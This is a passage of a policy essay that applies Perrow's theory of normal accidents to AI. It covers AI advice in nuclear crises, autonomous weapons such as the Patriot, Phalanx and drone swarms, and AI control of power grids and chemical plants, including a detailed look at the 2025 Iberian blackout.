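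Whether to abandon AI advice in a crisis is less certain. If experiments showed that leaders with AI advice escalated less often than leaders without it, giving up the advice would lead to more deaths, as giving up nuclear reactors did where coal replaced them. No one has yet shown this. Until someone does, a government can use AI during a crisis for tasks whose results staff can check, such as translating messages or finding documents, and leave recommendations about nuclear weapons to people.

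For detection, a suitable restriction would be to let AI flag an alarm as possibly false but never confirm one by itself. An AI that wrongly flagged a real attack as false would delay the response, but a country whose forces can survive a first strike could still retaliate after the delay.

Most of the demand for AI in these systems comes from the shortage of time to decide, which governments could reduce by taking their nuclear weapons off high alert. The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans* notes that India has sponsored a UN resolution calling for this since 1998. Missiles that take hours to prepare cannot be launched on a false alarm that lasts ten minutes. But they might not survive a surprise attack, so taking them off alert is safest for countries that also have nuclear-armed submarines at sea.

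## Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once a person has switched it on. Its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A remotely piloted drone, however advanced, is not autonomous, because its pilot chooses the target. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

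In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies Perrow's theory to these weapons. He classifies weapons by what a person can still do once they are running. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each attack, a supervised one attacks unless somebody stops it, and nobody can step in before a fully autonomous one has finished.

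Scharre compared weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and has to be aimed at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into any radar it finds, so its operator decides only that radars in that area are fair targets. If the software in both began to mistake civilian equipment for enemy radars, the Harpy would have far more time and space in which to find a wrong target, but it could destroy only one. A reusable drone with several missiles, which Scharre treated as hypothetical, could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition.

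### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Scharre uses the term damage potential for the harm a weapon could do before anyone corrects it. He gives no formula, but his account amounts roughly to this:

deaths = *N* × min(*M*, *r* × *t*) × *d*

Here *N* is the number of weapons with the same flaw, *M* the number of attacks each can make before its ammunition runs out, *r* the attacks each makes per minute, *t* the minutes until someone stops it, and *d* the average deaths per wrong attack. An operator who has to approve each attack can usually prevent a second mistake, even if they miss the first.

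The number of weapons matters most, because identical weapons run identical software. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target in a battle, and make their mistakes independently. On average, one soldier per battle will attack the wrong target, and the chance that ten or more will is roughly one in nine million. Now suppose that 1,000 autonomous weapons share a flaw that has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in any battle and makes all of them attack the wrong target when it does. The average is still one wrong attack per battle, but typically all 1,000 happen in one battle out of 1,000. Soldiers' mistakes are not fully independent, since soldiers share training and rumours, but thousands of them will hardly ever make the same mistake at the same moment. Scharre's worst case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack the army that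 launched them.

Such flaws are hard to find in advance. When eight American F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Everybody knew about the date line, but no test had revealed how it would affect the software. Scharre cites error rates of 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code even after rigorous testing, which would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors in the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines, though most would be harmless. Neural networks make mistakes that are even harder to predict. In one experiment, networks identified patterns resembling static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

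Autonomous weapons, unlike most reactors, face an enemy who looks for their flaws and can hack them, feed them false data, or learn their habits and trick them. A long peacetime record without accidents is therefore weak evidence that they are safe in war, since the 3/*n* rule assumes that conditions stay the same and an enemy will change them on purpose. Opposing weapons could also react to each other faster than either side's commanders could follow. A commentary in Foreign Policy (2018) compares this with a flash crash, in which trading programs drive share prices down within minutes. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading, but battlefields have nothing similar to stop a "flash war".

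Scharre developed the argument in his book *Army of None*. In a 2018 Carnegie Council talk of the same name, he asked what would happen when a Predator drone had as much autonomy as a self-driving car. In the 2016 report, he wanted armies to weigh the risk of accidents against military usefulness and to combine human and machine decisions whenever possible, but he did not conclude that they should abandon autonomous weapons. He used Perrow's explanation of accidents but not the second chart, so he did not say how large a risk would be too large.

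### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Scharre's main evidence comes from the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the Patriot battery and destroyed it without killing anyone. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. These were three of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024).

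Scharre regards the shootdowns as normal accidents. The system was complex, and upgrades that allowed it to fire automatically had made it more so. It was also tightly coupled. A British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory best. When several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the track of a nonexistent ballistic missile. This would have been hard to discover before the war.

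The Tornado case fits much less well. Scharre himself reports that tests had already shown that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for a missile homing in on its radar, but that nobody corrected the fault or included it in the crews' training. Exercises had also shown that the Patriot had trouble telling friend from foe, and pilots were afraid to fly near the batteries. In 2005 a Pentagon advisory panel said it was "puzzled" that the exercises had never led to a robust fix. An accident that follows from a known and neglected fault is closer to a component failure accident than to a system accident.

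Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attributes the neglect to how armed forces buy software. In the usual "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and soldiers try it only near the end, when major changes are too expensive. Raytheon, the manufacturer, had won a contract in 1985 to modernise the Patriot's software. After the shootdowns, army researchers studied how alert the crews were and ended by warning against blaming them for faults that dated from the original design. Experienced crews like those in high-reliability organisations might have helped, but Ding doubts that even they could have overruled the system with so little time and information.

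Ding proposes involving soldiers from the start and revising the software often. His example is an air force team whose program scheduled flights for the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When the program began to fail under the load, the team fixed it within 12 hours. This was one mission, and a scheduling error is less dangerous than a missile launch. His other three cases are all accidents, so we cannot learn from them how many systems built by the waterfall method never had one. But he shows that the armed forces could have prevented some of the accidents Scharre treats as normal. Better purchasing would probably have saved the Tornado, though perhaps not the F/A-18, so the Patriot is better evidence for improving such weapons than for giving them up.

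The Patriot also had a crew, so it is limited evidence about weapons without one. The crews did not prevent the shootdowns, so a minute of human supervision gave little protection. But each accident involved a single aircraft, and people could afterwards change how they used the batteries.

### A ship's gun

Many warships carry an automatic gun as a last defence against missiles. The American Phalanx has its own radar and, in automatic mode, detects incoming objects and fires at those it classifies as threats. An assessment should treat the gun, its ship, and any nearby ships and aircraft as one system.

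The gun system's interactions are fairly simple, because it searches for fast objects approaching over open water. Its coupling is extremely tight. A missile skimming the waves at 300 metres per second comes over the horizon about a minute and a half before it hits. It crosses the last 1,500 metres, where the gun is effective, in five seconds, which is too little time for a sailor to identify it, aim and fire.

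Phalanx guns have caused accidents, but small ones. During an exercise in 1989, a gun on the USS El Paso kept firing at a target drone as it fell, hit the USS Iwo Jima and killed one person. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's gun shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, and both crew members ejected safely. The gun empties its magazine in about half a minute and has a short range, so even a bad malfunction could hardly kill anyone beyond the people on one nearby ship or aircraft.

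Longer-range weapons can kill more people, even when a crew makes the decision to fire. In 1988 the USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly indicated that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work this out during a fight. According to Ding, an engineer at the contractor had argued fiercely in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this rate.

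People can also die when the gun is not used. In 1987, two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. In Perrow's terms, the gun has low catastrophic potential and costly alternatives, so navies should keep it and improve it, for instance by switching on automatic mode only when an attack is likely.

### A large swarm of attack drones

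A swarm that chooses its own targets is a very different case. Armies already use some of the parts. In their war, Russia and Ukraine both have drones that AI steers only over the last stretch, after an operator picks the target, which helps them hit even if jamming cuts the radio link. Activists told the Associated Press that drones that choose their own targets had attacked in a few places but were not yet in wide use (*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

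One of those few attacks may have taken place on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Ukrainian officers and specialists, operators sent the drone to the station, where its AI chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded against it. The Insider published this account in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, citing the New York Times.

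Much of the evidence comes from two unexploded drones from earlier attacks. They had no antennas for remote control, but that alone would prove little, since a drone can also follow a preprogrammed route. They also carried small Nvidia computers, and Ukrainian experts found code on one showing which objects the AI had learned to attack. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that an analyst in Washington called the strike the first documented case of its kind, provided the findings are confirmed. Even if they are, the deaths were only partly an accident, because people had deliberately sent an explosive to a petrol station in a city, and civilians could well have died even if the drone had hit its target.

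The strike gives some idea of scale. If a thousand drones shared a flaw and each killed three people, 3,000 would die, nearly as many as in the lower estimate for Bhopal. At a few hundred dollars each, the computers for all thousand drones would cost well under a million dollars. An accidental attack during a crisis could also start a war. Scharre points out that nobody would send a Harpy on patrol, because launching one is a decision to attack. But an army might well send reusable drones to patrol a tense border, and if they had authority to attack, the army would have left the decision to start fighting to software.

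A swarm also has more complex interactions than a gun. Each drone responds to the ground below, the other drones and whatever the enemy does to confuse it. If jamming cuts the radio links, nobody can call the drones back.

Instead of such a swarm, an army could use the same drones with a person approving the targets. If ten operators each need ten seconds to approve a target, they can approve a thousand targets in about 17 minutes. That is too slow for stopping an incoming missile, but in most attacks on vehicles or buildings an army can wait that long or assign more operators. Human approval also needs little bandwidth, since a drone can send one picture and receive a yes or no. Where jamming prevents even that, an operator can often choose the target before the link fails and leave the steering to AI. An army that required human approval would mainly lose the ability to attack targets that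 appear only after it has lost contact with its drones.

### If rivals keep the weapon

Even that loss may be too much if the other side does not accept the same loss. Suppose one country gives up weapons that choose their own targets and its enemy keeps them. The enemy's drones can keep finding targets despite jamming, react faster than any crew, and attack in numbers that human operators cannot match. The country that gave them up may lose battles or the war, and more of its people may then die than in any accident. Nor can that country easily check whether an enemy has kept a promise to give them up too, because a drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. The governments most likely to give up these weapons on their own are also the most careful, so the weapons would be left to the governments that care least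 about accidents.

This does not make the weapon safer, so its catastrophic potential on Perrow's second chart stays the same. But it raises the cost of alternatives, which can move a weapon from the region for abandonment to the region for restriction or even toleration. It also makes that cost depend on what other countries do. France's decision to keep its reactors did not make it more expensive for Germany to close its own. With weapons, a country may face little disadvantage in giving one up if every other country does too, but doing so alone can be ruinous.

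When investors feared Japanese competition in genetic engineering, Perrow answered that the public could get the same benefits from Japanese products. That answer is much weaker for autonomous weapons, because no country benefits from its enemy's drones. A country that leaves the weapons to a rival is also still exposed to accidents, since the rival's swarm could malfunction and attack the first country's people. Perrow's answer does work against an arms maker who complains only about lost exports.

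A better reply is that the objection compares autonomous drones with having no good drones. Perrow made the same mistake about nuclear power by comparing it with the wrong substitute. A country that requires human approval can still use drones, jamming and AI that steers to a chosen target. It can also defend itself against an enemy's swarm with automatic guns, without needing a swarm of its own. Autonomous weapons may also attack their own side, which makes their advantage doubtful.

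| Question | Ship's gun against missiles | Large swarm that chooses its own targets |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system? | Gun, radar, ship, and nearby ships and aircraft | Drones, their links and software, and everyone in the area |
| How complex is it? | Fairly simple | High, and an enemy adds to it |
| How tightly coupled? | Very tight, but only for seconds and at short range | Very tight once nobody can recall the drones |
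| Who could die? | Usually a few people, at worst those on one ship or aircraft | Thousands of bystanders, or more if it starts a war |
| Cost of doing without | High: sailors cannot react in time | Moderate: slower attacks and some missed targets |
| Verdict | Tolerate and improve | Abandon the authority to choose targets, keep the drones |

"Autonomous weapon" therefore covers both a weapon worth keeping and one worth giving up. The verdict on swarms is less certain. If a war showed that armies requiring human approval for attacks regularly lost to armies that didn't, the cost of alternatives would rise, and a government might reasonably restrict swarms instead of giving them up. It could allow them to target only military vehicles or radars, only where there are no civilians, and only for a short time. Swarms that target people in cities would still be hard to justify, because both the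 danger to bystanders and the need for human judgement are greatest there.

### Weapons bans that held and bans that failed

A treaty could reduce what a state loses by giving up autonomous weapons, if its rivals keep to it. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and no army is known to have used them widely since. Soldiers had other ways to disable an enemy, so they lost little from the ban.

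Submarines are the opposite case. Treaties of the 1930s required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking the ship. To do that, a submarine had to surface and give up surprise, its main advantage. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

The history of poison gas shows how much a weapons ban depends on the fear of retaliation. An 1899 declaration banned shells designed to spread it, but both sides used gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, the European powers had large stocks of gas and a 1925 treaty against using it, and they did not use it on each other's troops. But Italy had used gas in Ethiopia a few years earlier, and Japan used it in China, both against enemies who could not retaliate with gas.

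President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, is the best example of a country giving up a weapon on its own. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly built a much larger programme. The United States still lost little, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet programme did more visible harm at home, where anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people.

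The ban on anti-personnel mines supports the objection about rivals. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

Autonomous weapons in general resemble submarines more than blinding lasers, because armies value them and inspectors cannot easily see what their software allows. A ban on all autonomous weapons would probably fail. A ban on only those that target people has a better chance, because armies would keep their defensive guns and most of the military value of their drones. Inspectors would still struggle to detect cheating, but a weapon's sensors, training data and wreckage can provide some evidence, as they did in Zaporizhzhia.

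### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Many of the proposals fit the two verdicts. According to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), Cordula Droege of the International Committee of the Red Cross said a treaty should set limits that nobody may cross, above all against machines that target people, but need not ban every autonomous weapon. The Red Cross would also prohibit unpredictable weapons and restrict the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants much the same. Unlike Perrow, the Red Cross also objects on moral grounds to machines targeting people, so it would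 keep that ban even if the weapons never malfunctioned.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules should be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning.

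On 21 November they agreed to spend two more years working out an instrument. The experts may recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but the conference did not order negotiations on one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

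Supporters of a treaty could also leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, as other states did over landmines in 1997. A month before the conference, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had backed a call for negotiations. Without needing consensus, supporters could write stricter rules much sooner. But the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out, and a treaty without them would do little to reduce the disadvantage of restraint for a country that expects to fight one of them.

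## AI control of power grids and industrial plants

Perrow classed power grids, like dams, as tightly coupled but linear systems, and chemical plants as both tightly coupled and complex. A grid is tightly coupled because supply has to match demand every second, and a fault can spread across a country before anyone can intervene. But he regarded its interactions as mostly visible. Electricity flows from power stations along known lines to customers, and operators can usually tell which part has failed. AI could make those interactions much harder to follow.

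For a grid, the system to judge includes the AI, its sensors, the control rooms, the power stations and lines, and the solar panels on customers' roofs. For a chemical plant, it includes the tanks, valves and alarms, and the people who live nearby.

### From linear to complex

Automatic devices have protected grids for about a century. A conventional relay follows a rule, such as disconnecting a transformer if its voltage stays above a set level for half a second. An engineer can read the rule, test it and predict the relay's behavior. A learned controller is a model that engineers train, on past data or in simulations, to turn measurements into commands. It may take in thousands of measurements and adjust hundreds of devices at once, and nobody can tell why it issued a command by reading the numbers inside it.

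One controller can also link regions that are electrically far apart. If it sets voltages across a whole country, a faulty sensor in the north could change the voltages it sets in the south. This link exists only in the software, so a map of the grid would not show it. Perrow counted shared components like this as a sign of complexity.

Operators also lose practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the rare and difficult cases while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled. If an AI controls the grid, an operator who used to adjust voltages every day may do so only when the AI has failed.

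In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, official advice on using AI in computers that control physical equipment, from dams to traffic lights. The risks it lists include added complexity, decisions that are hard to explain, the loss of manual skills, and cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions". A model can also become less accurate as a plant changes and the training data go out of date.

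A learned controller worsens the existing problem of complexity in a chemical plant and could introduce that problem to a power grid.

### What AI already does

AI can forecast, advise or control. Forecasting is well established. Britain's grid operator, for example, uses machine-learning forecasts of solar output from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit company. A bad forecast can leave a grid short of power, but operators hold reserves to cover shortfalls and can compare one forecast with another.

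In the advisory role, AI recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. Engineers from a research arm of China's State Grid reported installing such a system, Grid Mind, in a control centre in Jiangsu province in 2019. It suggests voltage settings within a fraction of a second.

In closed-loop control, the AI acts without human approval. Companies have tried this on a small scale. In early 2022 the Japanese firms Yokogawa and JSR let an AI controller run part of a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves on a distillation column that engineers had operated by hand. The plant adopted the controller permanently the following year. Google has let AI run the cooling of some of its data centres since 2018.

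No operator of a national transmission grid appears to have given a trained model direct control of its network, though operators publish little about their control rooms. CISA gives examples of established and possible uses of AI at each level of an industrial system, but doesn't count how many plants have them. Some local controllers already run small trained models to spot anomalies or balance loads. Predictive models warn of equipment faults and recommend maintenance, while language models are used mostly in the business offices.

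### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some of them for 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate. None of the causes in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) involved AI. The causes are still useful for judging AI control because they show what a learned controller would have had to handle.

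The central problem was voltage, which depends partly on reactive power. This is energy that moves back and forth between the equipment's electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Some power stations and large coils called shunt reactors absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), power began to swing back and forth across the grid shortly after noon, first for five minutes and then for another three. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some of the coils because the voltage had dropped too low during the swings.

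From 12:32 the voltage climbed. Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when they generated less they also absorbed less, and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected automatically to avoid damage, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more within the next two seconds. Each loss pushed the voltage up and caused the next. Within 22 seconds of the transformer disconnecting, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe.

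The automatic defences worked as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly to handle a shortage of generation. The defences cut off customers to reduce demand, which does not lower the voltage and can raise it.

According to ENTSO-E, only about 58 per cent of the capacity of Spain's coils was connected at 12:32. Operators could have connected the rest as a remedy, but staff had to do this by hand and there was not enough time.

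This looks a lot like a system accident, since no single fault would have caused it alone, and it happened in a kind of system that Perrow thought was linear. Operators could not see some of the parts involved. pv magazine reports that local network companies had no actual production data from generators smaller than one megawatt, most of which were rooftop solar panels. Even without AI, then, the grid had become more complex than Perrow's chart shows.

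But much of the danger was known. In a presentation at Cambridge, Bialek (2026) stressed that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. Some conventional power stations had failed to absorb as much reactive power as the rules required, and they faced no penalty for it. According to Power Magazine, the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 failure in south-east Europe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is typical of famous disasters, where people knew about the hazards beforehand and institutions did not act on them. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denies having failed, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The panel did not assign blame. As with the Patriot, neglected faults like these are a reason to improve the system.

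### Where a learned controller would have helped or harmed

AI could have helped most during the morning, when operators still had time to think. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 coils, reconnected five lines and changed two other voltage settings. They switched one coil in the south six times in three hours.

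Control rooms typically have programs that calculate what would happen if a line or power station failed, but these run only every five or ten minutes. Operators who switch equipment faster than that cannot see the consequences of one action before taking the next. A model trained to imitate the slow calculation could estimate the result in a second and warn operators when the grid was losing its ability to hold the voltage down. The public reports do not document which tools the Spanish operators had, so outsiders cannot tell how much this warning would have helped. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own many Spanish power stations, paid for EPRI's review and would benefit from attention falling on the control room.

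Advice would have been useless in the last minute and a half because nobody had time to read it and act. A closed-loop controller could have connected the remaining coils within seconds, but so could an ordinary relay that connects a coil when the voltage passes a set level. The panel recommended automatic control of the coils and described its solutions, none of which requires machine learning, as already technically feasible.

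A learned controller could also have made the blackout worse. If engineers had trained it to damp power swings, it might have reconnected lines and cut exports as the operators did, but faster, and reached the same dangerous voltage sooner. It would have lacked data on the rooftop panels. If its training simulations had assumed that power stations obeyed the rules, it would have relied on them for more help than they gave. Europe had never had a blackout of this kind, so the controller's training data would have contained no example of one.

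Good test results would not have removed these dangers. Kroll and colleagues use the example of Boeing, which argued to regulators that a flight-control subsystem was safe in the 737 MAX because it had worked well in a military tanker. The subsystem in the new aircraft differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and two of the aircraft crashed. Similarly, a controller that performs well on one grid could fail on another, or on the same grid after a few years in which new solar farms are added.

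### Deaths in a long blackout

Newspapers linked fewer than a dozen deaths to the Iberian blackout, mostly from fires, generator fumes and failed medical equipment. A count like this misses people who died because losing power made their heart or lung disease worse. To include them, epidemiologists compare all deaths during a blackout with the number they would normally expect.

Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to New York City for about a day, caused 90 extra deaths there, or roughly 11 per million inhabitants. At the same rate, a day without power for 50 million people would kill about 560.

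The best evidence on long blackouts comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed the grid in September 2017 and many people had no electricity for months. Carlos Santos-Burgoa and colleagues estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the following February, in a population of about 3.3 million. The storm, damaged roads and a shortage of medical care all contributed, so the blackout alone caused fewer deaths than this.

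| Basis for the estimate | Extra deaths per million a day | 50 million people without power for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | about 11 | about 8,000 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | about 5.5 | about 4,000 |

Neither row accounts for extreme weather. Brian Stone and colleagues simulated a multi-day blackout during a heatwave in Phoenix, Arizona, and estimated about 13,000 deaths in that city alone. They assumed that most people would stay in homes without air conditioning, so the estimate is probably too high, but it shows that a blackout's death toll depends heavily on the season.

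A very bad blackout could therefore kill thousands of people, about as many as died at Bhopal. Most would be users of the grid, whom Perrow classed as second-party victims. A software fault alone would rarely keep the power off for two weeks. Engineers restarted the undamaged Iberian grid within a day, for example. To cause such a long outage, the fault would also have to destroy equipment such as large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. In a chemical plant the danger is a fire, an explosion or a toxic release, and many of the victims would be bystanders.

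### The case for AI control

Supporters of AI control argue that people cannot run a grid that relies heavily on solar and wind power. A traditional operator directed perhaps a few hundred large power stations, whose output changed slowly. An operator may now have to account for millions of solar panels, batteries and electric cars, and clouds can cut a whole region's output within minutes. The Iberian collapse was far too fast for people to stop.

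The evidence from Spain supports only part of this argument. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that neither too much renewable energy nor too little inertia (the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators) caused the blackout. Wind and solar plants contributed because the rules had them operate without responding to voltage. Spain's grid operator has since begun authorising them to help control voltage. A fixed rule is usually fast enough when a grid needs a response within seconds.

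The case for AI is stronger where there are too many possible decisions for a conventional program to search in time, such as when choosing the cheapest safe combination of thousands of batteries and power stations for the next 15 minutes. Without AI, operators may keep a wider safety margin and waste some wind and solar power.

That waste can lead to deaths. The Iberian grid supplies roughly 300 TWh a year. Suppose AI control let it replace 3 TWh of gas power, 1 per cent of the total, with wind and solar power that would otherwise be wasted. At Kharecha and Hansen's rate of 2.82 deaths per TWh for gas, this would save about eight lives a year. One extra day-long blackout every 65 years or so would cancel that gain if it killed 560 people. The benefit would be larger if AI prevented blackouts, but nobody has enough experience with closed-loop control of a grid to know whether it would prevent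 more than it caused. An AI that only advised operators could provide much of the same benefit, since a person has time to approve a plan for the next 15 minutes.

### AI behind fixed limits

Engineers could also let the AI issue commands but pass each one through a separate, simple program that blocks any command that would push the system past fixed physical limits. Suppose the voltage at a substation is 418 kilovolts, the limit is 420, and the AI orders a coil disconnected. The program calculates that this would add 4 kilovolts and blocks the command. Engineers can check the program without understanding the AI, much as they can check a relay.

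The arrangement works only if the limits are set well, and Spain's upper voltage limit was too high. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt lines between 380 and 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435. Its power stations were allowed to disconnect above 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, and some disconnected even earlier because of wrong settings. A program that enforced the Spanish limit would have let the AI raise the voltage to a level at which power stations were already disconnecting. The European limit would have been 15 to 20 kilovolts below the voltages at which stations were allowed to disconnect.

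A program that checks commands one at a time can also miss a harmful combination, because it may be safe to disconnect any one of ten coils but not all ten. The program therefore needs to check the state of the whole grid, which makes it more complex and harder to verify. Fixed limits work better on a single distillation column, where engineers can measure the few temperatures and pressures that matter.

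### Official advice on industrial control

CISA and its partners advise owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, and to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They say owners should be able to switch off AI features and return to ordinary automation or manual control. The agencies also prefer systems that send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the plant's network. Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems.

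The advice is voluntary and relies on people, who may not react in time. The agencies partly acknowledge this, warning that when an AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. For such cases they suggest safety thresholds and readings from other sensors that would prompt a person to step in, but in Spain that person would have had 22 seconds to act after the first transformer tripped.

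The oil and gas industry already has a method for judging safety equipment, and *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) extends it to AI. All three authors work for Equinor, the Norwegian energy company. The paper starts with the bow-tie diagram, which has a dangerous event, such as a gas leak, at its centre. Barriers that should prevent the event are on the left, and those that should limit the damage are on the right. A barrier may be a piece of equipment, such as a shutdown valve, or a task for the crew.

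AI can itself be a safety barrier, for instance by shutting down equipment when it detects an accident developing. It can also affect other barriers, by monitoring whether a valve still works or by helping operators find the cause when hundreds of alarms sound at once. For each use, engineers then ask how the AI could strengthen or weaken that barrier on that particular installation. They must consider errors in the model, and staff who trust the AI too much or forget how to work without it. Training data are a particular problem because plants have plenty of data on normal operation and very little on accidents.

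The framework is useful because it has engineers assess the whole plant instead of the model's test scores. It also requires barriers to be as independent of each other as possible. This counts against letting one AI both run a process and decide when to shut it down, since a single error could disable both control and protection. But Ringstad and colleagues only outline the method and leave the practical tools for later work, so engineers cannot yet use it to determine how much risk a given use of AI would add.

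### Smaller targets

In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow proposed a less drastic remedy than abandonment. He wanted companies that run critical infrastructure to break up and disperse their operations, so that an accident would do less harm whatever its cause. *Risky business*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes his conclusion that prevention "will always fall short", so society should "reduce the size of our vulnerable targets". The reviewer agreed with the aim but thought it politically unlikely, because companies concentrate their operations to save money.

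Decoupling protected most of Europe in April 2025. At 12:33:21 the lines between Spain and France disconnected automatically, and the rest of the continent kept its power, apart from a small area of southern France. Portugal, which was tightly connected to Spain, lost power along with it.

Yet the same connections helped to end the blackout. Spanish engineers tried to restart several regions separately and failed in six of them, including Galicia and Andalusia, so they had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. France and Morocco also supplied power for the restart. A grid of isolated regions would have smaller blackouts but probably more of them, and each would be harder to end. Connections that can be cut quickly in an emergency and restored afterwards keep most of the benefit of a connected grid.

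Software is easier to divide than a grid. Each region could have its own controller, with no authority over the others, and operators could install an update in one region and wait a few weeks before installing it in the next. Regions could also use models from different makers, which would give the variety that Maas recommended. Regulators could limit how much generation any one controller may switch at once. A limit of 3,000 megawatts, the sudden loss that the continental European grid keeps reserves to survive, would not be enough on its own. The Iberian grid collapsed after losing about 2,500 megawatts because the danger came from voltage, so a controller would also need a separate limit on reactive power.

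Dividing control in this way lowers the catastrophic potential while keeping the benefit. It also weakens the case for abandoning AI control altogether, since a fault in one small region would rarely kill many people if the neighbouring regions still work.

| Role of the AI | Complexity | Coupling | Who could die | Cost of doing without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Low: operators can compare forecasts | Loose, thanks to reserves | Few | Moderate: more reserves and wasted power | Tolerate and improve |
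| Advising operators | Moderate: the advice can mislead | Loose if there are minutes to check it | Few, unless operators stop checking | Moderate: slower and poorer decisions | Tolerate and improve |
| Controlling one plant process or a small region, behind fixed limits | High, but contained | Tight | Tens to hundreds, more near toxic chemicals | Moderate, and higher as solar and wind power grow | Restrict |
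| Controlling a whole grid, or replacing a plant's safety shutdown | High: hidden links between regions or barriers | Very tight | Thousands | Low while relays, regional control and human planning work | Abandon |

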